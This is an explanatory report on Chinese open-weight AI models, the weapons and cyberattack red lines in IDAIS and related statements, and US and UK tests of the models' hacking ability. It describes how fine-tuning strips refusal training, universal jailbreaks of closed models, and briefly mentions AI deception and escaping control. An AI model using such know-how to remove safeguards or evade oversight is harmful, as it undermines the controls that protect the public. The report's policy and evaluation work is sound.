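# Chinese Open-Weight AI Models and the Weapons Red Lines Chinese Scientists Have Endorsed

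## What open weights, uplift and red lines are

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and change it. Chinese companies, chiefly DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, publish many of the strongest ones, and people outside China use them too. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026.

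Chinese scientists and institutions have also endorsed red lines for AI, meaning capabilities or behaviours that AI systems must never have or show. Two of these red lines are that AI must not help people build weapons of mass destruction and must not carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who uses the model and for what, so it is unclear whether anyone can keep publishing weights and still hold to these red lines.

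### Weights, and what publishing them allows

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese open-weight model in December 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research on AI risks, describes a range of options between full secrecy and full openness. At the open end, some developers publish only the weights, and a few also publish the training data and code. "Open source" properly describes only those few, though people use the term loosely for any model that can be downloaded. Licences also differ, though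 their terms will not stop someone who already intends a crime. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture, lists DeepSeek's models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, while Kimi K3's licence requires hosting businesses above a revenue threshold to sign a separate agreement.

People can run an open-weight model on their own computers without the developer's involvement. This lets a hospital keep patient records on its own premises and a researcher study the model's internals. It also means the developer cannot log requests or close the account of a user who asks for help with a weapon.

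A downloadable model can still be too large for a laptop. The technology journalist 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the files for K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, which is too much for any single consumer graphics card. Other companies can host the model, which is part of the commercial reason for releasing it. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other firms meet that demand on their own machines.

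Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a modest set of examples to adapt it to a new task. A developer in a small language community might use fine-tuning to teach a model that language. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the public weights, so fine-tuning can remove them. Researchers have built fine-tuning methods meant to resist such tampering, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes are enough to undo the current ones. Filters outside the model, which screen requests and answers, are even easier to remove because whoever runs the weights can leave them out.

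The hardware and skill this takes limit who can do it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that for the largest models the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But they add that one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered copy, which ordinary users can then download.

Data filtering withstands tampering better because it removes hazardous material before training, leaving no hidden knowledge for an attacker to bring back. In joint work by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, it resisted malicious fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. But Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it.

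### Why publication cannot be undone

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model's files, which deters casual users but does not remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot fix flaws in those copies. It can only publish a new version, and people who find a flaw useful will not switch. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user by changing the model on its own servers.

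Safeguards on closed models can fail too. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. xAI and Google can patch these models, whereas a developer can't patch open weights that others have already downloaded. If someone stole a closed model's weights, the model would be in much the same position as an open one, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

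So an open-weight model has to be judged against the red lines before release. Tse and colleagues, in a framework developed jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, also use yellow lines, which are early-warning thresholds below the red ones. They argue that an open-weight model should count as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed model would. A closed model's operator can reduce some of the danger by monitoring and restricting use, but an open-weight model's developer can't do this once other people run the model on their own servers.

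### Uplift and marginal risk

Whether a model crosses a red line against helping people build weapons depends partly on the people using it. Testing for this therefore means measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it.

In an invented example, three groups of 100 beginners attempt the same difficult laboratory task. Ten succeed in the group with web search alone, 24 in the group that also has an older model anyone can already download, and 30 in the group with a newly published model.

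- Uplift of the new model over web search: 30% − 10% = 20 percentage points, or a threefold increase.
- Added by the new model over the older one: 30% − 24% = 6 percentage points, or a 1.25-fold increase.

The 20 points measure absolute uplift. The 6 points are the main part of marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that from tools already available, including other models. Estimating risk from a success rate also requires the number of people who would try and the damage each success would do. If 50 people with bad intentions attempted the task, the new model would lead to 10 more successes than if they had only web search, and 3 more than if they had the tools available the day before release. Both figures are correct, but a critic of the release will cite the first and its developer the second.

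The right baseline for measuring uplift is the help the same person could actually have obtained without the new release. Suppose the older downloadable model did not exist, and the only alternative were a closed model that would raise the success rate to 40% if it answered freely. Compared with that 40%, the new release seems to add nothing. But if the closed model refuses nearly all such requests, and its developer bans accounts that persist, people might reach only 12% with it. The new release then adds 18 points. Few tests establish this baseline, and Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

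Judging each release by its marginal risk also misses how small increases add up, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. If four later releases each added another 6 percentage points, each increase would look as modest as the first, but 54 in 100 beginners would succeed, compared with 10 in 100 using web search.

### Ability, refusal and human success

Tests of these models measure different things, but reports often conflate the results. A capability test measures what the model can do by itself, such as how many expert questions it answers correctly. In a refusal test, researchers send the model harmful requests and measure the share it answers, called the compliance rate. In a human trial, researchers give some people the model and others only the internet, then compare how well they perform.

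A model that does well on tests does not necessarily help people succeed in the laboratory. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts by early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The tasks stood in for the main steps of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong technical details, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single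 model.

That result is less reassuring than it first appears. Only nine people finished, so the trial could not rule out that AI doubled the success rate. The group with AI also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models also date from mid-2025.

The results were quite different for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The laboratory trial used models of the same generation, so the difference in results is probably due more to the tasks than to the models, since computer work requires little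 manual skill. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often outscored the novices using them. A human trial can therefore understate what a model can do, and what a more practised user might get out of it.

Refusal is also separate from capability. The Next Web describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which a GLM model refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. A low score on a hazardous task may therefore mean that the model refused or that it lacked the ability, and scoring rules can hide which. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, counted refusals as zero when they scored models on one set of virology problems.

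A refusal test also does not show whether people get help, because a model can comply readily and be wrong. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90% of the participants with AI reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the laboratory trial, the developers' safety classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous content) were off, and the models still did not significantly raise the completion rate.

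A refusal test has a further weakness with open weights, because it covers only the model as published, and users can alter it afterwards. Tse and colleagues recommend judging such a model by what a well-resourced user could extract after altering it. For the red line on cyberattacks, a capability test becomes more relevant than any trial with volunteers, because a model that carries out an attack by itself has no human to assist. Such a test can be run on a cyber range, a simulated network built for the purpose.

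### The models, and how far behind they are

Most of the evidence concerns the models below. Qwen is a large family of models in many sizes, and researchers often use the smaller ones for experiments.

| Developer | Model | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | August 2025 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | April 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 |
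| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | April 2025 and February 2026 |

R1 drew attention because it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. K3.1 Pro is K3 with a lot of further training. Moonshot began offering it through its own service on 23 October 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and published the weights on 4 November.

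On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka measured each model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index that combines many tests. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first closed model to reach. Its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

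The lag was 64 days when the weights came out, and it grows each day until somebody publishes a stronger open model. The figure also excludes models that closed developers have built but not released. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 higher, at four months.

Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis that predates K3.1 Pro, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One plausible reason is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to the public questions.

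An overall figure also averages abilities that differ widely. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reproduces Moonshot's own comparison, in which K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 51.7 to 42.5 on a test of extended coding but lost 38.1 to 68.1 on a test of scientific computing. The three-month lag is therefore a poor guide to how far the model trails in biology or chemistry. Hacking ability has to be measured separately, as US and UK government testers have done.

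## The weapons and cyberattack red lines Chinese signatories have endorsed

A test can show that a model has crossed a red line only if the line is precise enough to test. The weapons and cyberattack lines come mainly from a statement that 24 scientists and policy experts signed in Beijing in March 2024. Chinese scientists have since signed several more statements, and Chinese companies have made their own safety promises in quite different words.

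A chief executive who signs a scientists' statement gives a personal opinion, which does not commit the company. Similarly, a company's promise does not commit the Chinese government.

### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists write joint statements on the extreme risks of AI. At the second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, they agreed on the five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Three concern self-replication, power-seeking and deception. The other two concern weapons and cyberattacks:

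- **Weapons.** AI systems must not "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention" or "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction".
- **Cyberattacks.** AI systems must not be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

Thirteen of the 24 signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* came from China. They included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu; and three leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that co-hosted the meeting. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* notes that Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, also signed. Four signatories came from industry: Zhang Peng, chief executive of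 Zhipu AI (now Z.ai); Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; and Edward Tian, chairman of AsiaInfo. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Alibaba signed.

The signatories also proposed how governments should enforce the red lines. Developers would register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, which would give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. The signatories also wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

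They put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that a model will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous testing or mathematical proof. A developer that publishes weights without testing for these dangers has not met that burden, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

The statement contains no numerical thresholds. It also does not mention open weights, even though the power to stop a dangerous model's distribution has little effect once its developer has published the weights.

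On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). No Chinese ministry signed, so the meeting is evidence of official interest, not state endorsement.

### What scientists have signed since

The scientists next met in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from that meeting, would require developers to demonstrate to "domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing. For a Chinese model, those authorities are the Chinese government. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief scientist, signed the statement.

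The Shanghai statement of July 2025 dealt mainly with AI systems that deceive people and escape their control. Its signatories called for safety evaluations, monitoring before and after deployment, and "global verifiable red lines" with an international body to coordinate standards. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the red lines as behavioural, meaning they limit what AI systems do.

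Such limits are hard to apply to open-weight models because the developer cannot control how downloaded copies behave. The Beijing line on cyberattacks is easier to apply because it concerns what a model can do, which a tester can measure before release.

The Chinese signatories in Shanghai again included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Fu Ying. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI developer StepFun, also signed, as did Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. Their signatures tie the statement more closely to the Chinese state than the Beijing statement was, though IDAIS lists them as individuals. Nobody from Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba is on the list.

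Two months later, on 22 September 2025, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by then, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. It mentions engineered pandemics as a danger but proposes no specific red lines.

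The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run the campaign, and its website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, gives examples of possible red lines. One would ban deploying systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". Another would ban the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". The second ban would include agents that can carry out a whole attack on well-defended infrastructure by themselves, and agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

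Publishing the weights of such an agent would be a very clear case of uncontrolled release. But the organisers stress that the campaign does not endorse any specific red line, so signing the call does not mean endorsing these examples.

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance signed the Global Call as individuals. Z.ai, BAAI and the Beijing institute signed as organisations. Z.ai has therefore backed the idea of international red lines as a company, without committing itself to a particular one. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not sign as organisations.

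The scientists addressed open weights directly at the April 2026 IDAIS meeting in London. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the declaration's full text in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

On cyberattacks, the London signatories want governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds. A model above a threshold would have to be tested before deployment, and its developer would have to delay wider release to give defenders time to fix the flaws the model can exploit. The signatories consider this delay particularly important for open-weight releases, "which are irreversible". They want a legal agreement to back up these requirements because they do not think voluntary promises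 are enough.

On biology, the signatories describe the safeguards on current models, especially open-weight ones, as fragile and easy to get around. They recommend that developers of frontier open-weight models filter hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data, but warn that filtering alone will not be a lasting solution. They also argue that only vetted users, such as researchers at approved institutions, should have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities until society has better defences.

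Because nobody vets the people who download a model, a developer that followed this advice could publish the weights only if the model lacked those capabilities, either because it was too weak or because filtering had worked. The London statement therefore has much greater consequences for open release than the Beijing one, though it leaves governments and developers to set the thresholds.

### What the companies promised

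Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). The 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models.

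They also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company had adequately reduced them. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, as saying that in the extreme case the companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

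That amounts to a release rule, but each company chooses the threshold and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The threshold clause refers to "severe risks" without singling out weapons or cyberattacks. For an open-weight model, "adequately mitigated" should mean that the safeguards still work after users tamper with the model. Z.ai has since developed thresholds for open-weight models in its joint framework with Concordia AI.

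DeepSeek and Alibaba signed a different text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu AI but not Moonshot AI, signed it in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, protect data and infrastructure, disclose their models' limitations, and have experts attack each model before release to look for weaknesses (red-teaming).

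The commitments do not mention weapons of mass destruction. The priorities for testing large models are understanding, reasoning, decision-making and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. The cybersecurity passages cover protecting the companies' own systems from attackers, rather than preventing a model from attacking other systems. A company could therefore keep every promise in the document and still release a model that crossed both Beijing red lines.

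The commitments address open release in only half a sentence, where the companies promise "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The Chinese wording is slightly more specific because it ties the measures to the moment of open-sourcing, but neither version explains which measures would be appropriate or when a company should keep a model closed.

Singer sees this as an important difference from the Seoul commitments, which focus on red lines. He suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI.

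The companies' promises have some state support. The industry ministry guides the alliance that organised them, and CAICT, which announced them, belongs to the ministry. Singer points out that an earlier pledge by the same alliance helped shape Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2024 text may therefore foreshadow regulation, but it contains no commitment on weapons for regulators to adopt.

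In July 2025 CAICT and other institutions released an updated version through a government-backed network of AI safety institutions. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps the sentence on open source and adds a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios". It does not specify which scenarios count, though CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse at the launch event. Concordia AI reports that five more companies had signed, none of them among the four covered here. CAICT also published 43 examples of companies carrying out the commitments, which Concordia AI found too generic to show what any single company did.

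The table shows which of the four developers signed each text, as a company or through one of its officers.

| Text | Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Moonshot AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Chief executive, personally | No | No | No |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Company | No | No | No |
| Venice statement, September 2024 | Chief scientist, personally | No | No | No |
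| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | Company | Company | Company | No |
| Shanghai statement, July 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Global Call, September 2025 | Company | No company signature | No company signature | No company signature |

Zhang Peng also signed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), which records no signatures from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

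The claim that Chinese AI developers have endorsed the weapons red line rests largely on Z.ai, and its chief executive signed the Beijing lines only in a personal capacity. DeepSeek and Alibaba have made general safety promises. Moonshot, which publishes the strongest Chinese open-weight model, has signed none of the texts in the table. Whether a company has signed doesn't show how carefully it tests its models, or whether it tests them at all.

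### The Chinese state's position

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 comes closer to a government position. A national standards committee published it in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that attackers could use it to automate cyberattacks. The framework is voluntary guidance and does not set a capability level above which a developer must withhold a model's weights.

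The Chinese authorities thus recognise the same dangers as the scientists but have not adopted the scientists' red lines. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), in practice they still focus on whether AI-generated content follows state rules rather than on catastrophic misuse. The account also suggests that China may be more open to cooperating against cyber, biological and chemical misuse than to proposals about AI escaping human control.

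### Turning the lines into tests

The table below restates each of these red lines and promises as a condition that a model or its developer either meets or fails. The conditions are an interpretation of the texts, and the last column lists what the signatories or drafters would still have to settle.

| Line or promise | A breach would occur if... | Still to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, weapons design | People with the model succeed at design tasks more often than similar people without it, by more than a set margin | The margin, the people and the tools the comparison group may use |
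| Beijing, weapons conventions | The model gives help that only a prohibited weapons programme would need | Who judges the purpose |
| Beijing, cyberattacks | The model completes an attack by itself that would cause losses above a set amount | The amount, the permitted human help and the number of attempts |
| Global Call's example on weapons | A developer deploys a model that helps with any stage of developing a weapon | How much help counts |
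| Global Call's example on cyberattacks | A developer releases an agent able to disrupt critical infrastructure without controlling who uses it | Which controls are enough |
| London, cyberattacks | A developer releases a model above an agreed threshold without testing and delay | The threshold and the length of the delay |
| Seoul | A company deploys a model above its own risk threshold without adequate safeguards | The threshold, which each company sets |
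| Chinese industry commitments | A company releases a model without red-teaming, or publishes it without suitable safety measures | Which measures are suitable |

The hardest word in the Beijing weapons line is "substantially". Let p₁ be the share of people who complete a task with the model, and p₀ the share of similar people who complete it without. To avoid creating a danger of their own, researchers would use harmless tasks that need the same skills as weapons design. The model crosses the line if:

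p₁ − p₀ > d

Here d is the smallest increase that counts as substantial. The signatories did not give a value for d or say what people without the model may use instead.

Both gaps can affect whether a model crosses the line. In the invented trial described earlier, the new model added 20 percentage points over web search but only 6 over an older downloadable model. If d is 10 points, the new model crosses the line when compared with web search but not when compared with the older model.

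A difference in percentage points may also be the wrong measure for something so rare. If a model raised the success rate from 0.1% to 1%, it would add less than one percentage point, but ten times as many people would succeed. For a weapon that could kill thousands, most people would probably call that substantial. A sensible version of the red line would therefore also limit the ratio or the expected number of additional successes.

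The Beijing line refers to the ability to "design" weapons, and someone who can design a weapon may still be unable to make it. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI made no significant difference to the completion rate, mostly tested making. The computer-based tasks on which Zhang and colleagues found large gains are closer to design. A strict reader of the line would therefore give more weight to Zhang and colleagues' result, which is the more worrying of the two. However, the IDAIS website summarises the line as covering systems that "enable building" such weapons, which would make the laboratory trial directly relevant too.

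The line also applies to "actors" in general, so it covers experts as well as beginners. A model might do little for a beginner, who lacks the practical skills, but save a trained biologist months of work. The London signatories want governments to test whether models help either group.

The reference to the weapons conventions is even harder to test. These treaties bind states, and they forbid work largely based on its purpose, since the same pathogen or chemical can be used in a vaccine programme or a weapon. A model's answer usually doesn't reveal what the user intends. A tester could check whether the model helps with requests that have no plausible peaceful use, but this part of the red line offers little guidance on other requests.

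For cyberattacks, the terms "autonomously" and "serious" are hard to apply. A tester could give a model a goal on a cyber range and see whether it breaks in and reaches the target without further help. But a real attacker might choose the victim, supply a stolen password and restart the model when it gets stuck, and it is unclear whether that attack would still be autonomous. A model that only makes a skilled hacker ten times faster does not cross the Beijing line, even though the damage could be just as great.

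"Serious financial losses" has no figure attached either, and a loss that a large bank could easily absorb could close a small hospital. A cyber range can show that a model took control of a simulated company's network, but someone then has to estimate what the same attack would cost a real company. "Equivalent harm" requires a further judgement, such as how many hours without power are as bad as a given financial loss.

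The tester must also decide how often the model has to succeed. Suppose it completes the attack in one run out of ten. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 runs is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Someone with the weights can repeat the attack as often as their computers allow. But a real defender might notice the failed attempts and block the next ones, and a test range without active defenders would not capture this. It seems reasonable to count an open-weight model as "able" to carry out the attack even if its success rate is low.

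The Beijing weapons line concerns whether a system increases people's ability to develop weapons, so a developer can argue that people could already get the same help elsewhere. That defence fails for the cyberattack line, which concerns what a system can do by itself. A model that can carry out such attacks crosses the line even if other models already can. The cyberattack line also applies to closed models, including unreleased ones.

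By April 2026, the London signatories thought some frontier systems could carry out offensive operations that had once taken specialists weeks. These systems could also find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to the statement Tsinghua AIR published. This description nearly fits systems that cross the Beijing red line, though the signatories did not say that any had crossed it. They predicted that within a year, groups and individuals with minimal capacity would gain access to some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states.

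The scientists have moved responsibility for testing away from developers. In Beijing they wanted developers to prove that their models were safe, and in Venice they wanted national authorities to receive that proof. In London they proposed that leading AI countries build their own capacity to test models for cyber and biological dangers. They also want authorities to have early access to potentially dangerous models, so that developers do not make the most important decisions alone. They did not assign the testing to any institution or propose pass marks. Testers have had to choose their own pass marks, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI did for their framework of yellow and red lines.

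## US and UK government tests of Chinese models

The US and UK governments have both published tests of Chinese open-weight models, but neither judges the models against the scientists' red lines. They mainly compare the Chinese models with the best American ones, and most of the published results concern hacking. The results are most relevant to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, because some tests require a model to attack a whole simulated company network by itself.

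The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests Chinese models for the US government. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does so for the British government.

### CAISI's first three assessments

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). DeepSeek's models trailed furthest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the strongest of the three.

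The announcement was openly political. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, described the work as an evaluation of American AI against "adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". This political framing is a good reason to check CAISI's figures against those of other testers.

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Two of the benchmarks covered hacking. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden string of text. CVE-Bench requires the model to attack web applications with known flaws. The table shows CAISI's figures for the percentage of tasks each model solved.

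| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss (open-weight) | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

K2 Thinking came out ten months after R1 and scored nearly twice as high on CVE-Bench. It scored 14 points higher on CVE-Bench than V3.1, which came out three months before it, but no higher on Cybench.

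gpt-oss is the most useful comparison for marginal risk because OpenAI had already published its weights. K2 Thinking scored 8 points higher than gpt-oss on CVE-Bench but almost 10 points lower on Cybench. On these figures, releasing K2 Thinking gave attackers little they could not already download from an American company.

DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in April 2026. CAISI found it was about eight months behind the leading American models and roughly level with GPT-5, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and two of them were not public, while DeepSeek chose which results to report. CAISI also checked its setup of the model by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on one science benchmark.

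The eight-month figure is an average over five fields, one of which is hacking. The hacking test was CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of them, compared with 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That put it level with GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models.

### CAISI's capability scale

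Some benchmarks are much harder than others, so a simple average of a model's percentages would be misleading. CAISI instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, based on which tasks each model gets right or wrong.

If a model has ability A and a task has difficulty D, the model's chance of solving the task is:

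p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

This is CAISI's formula rewritten in the points its charts use. The scale is based on odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1, and one that solves it nine times in ten has odds of 9. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by 10, so 200 points multiplies them by the square root of 10, or about 3.

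V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points. GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are therefore 10^(460/400), or about 14 times V4 Pro's. What that means in percentages depends on how hard the task is:

| V4 Pro's chance | V4 Pro's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 127 | 99% |

So the same 460-point difference corresponds to a gap of 51 percentage points on a hard task and 9 on an easy one. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true difference is probably between 420 and 500 points, which makes GPT-5.5's odds between 11 and 18 times V4 Pro's.

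The formula represents a model's ability as a single number, which is a poor fit for a model that is good at mathematics but bad at breaking into networks. CAISI partly addressed this in its next report by fitting a separate scale for hacking. Scores on that scale can't be compared with scores on the overall scale.

### GLM-5.2 and ExploitBench

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI (2026) released its assessment on 17 July. By then CAISI had added a more realistic hacking test, ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 real flaws dating from after 2023 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and must write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model can turn a known flaw into an attack,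 but not whether it can discover new flaws.

A model can earn up to 16 flags on each task, depending on how powerful its exploit is. The lowest flags are for reaching the flawed code and crashing the program. The highest are for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any commands on the target. The score is the percentage of available flags the model earns, so a model that earned five flags on every task would score 31% without taking control of any target.

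In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. The gap with Opus 4.8 was narrower on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 48.4%. Across all its hacking benchmarks, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

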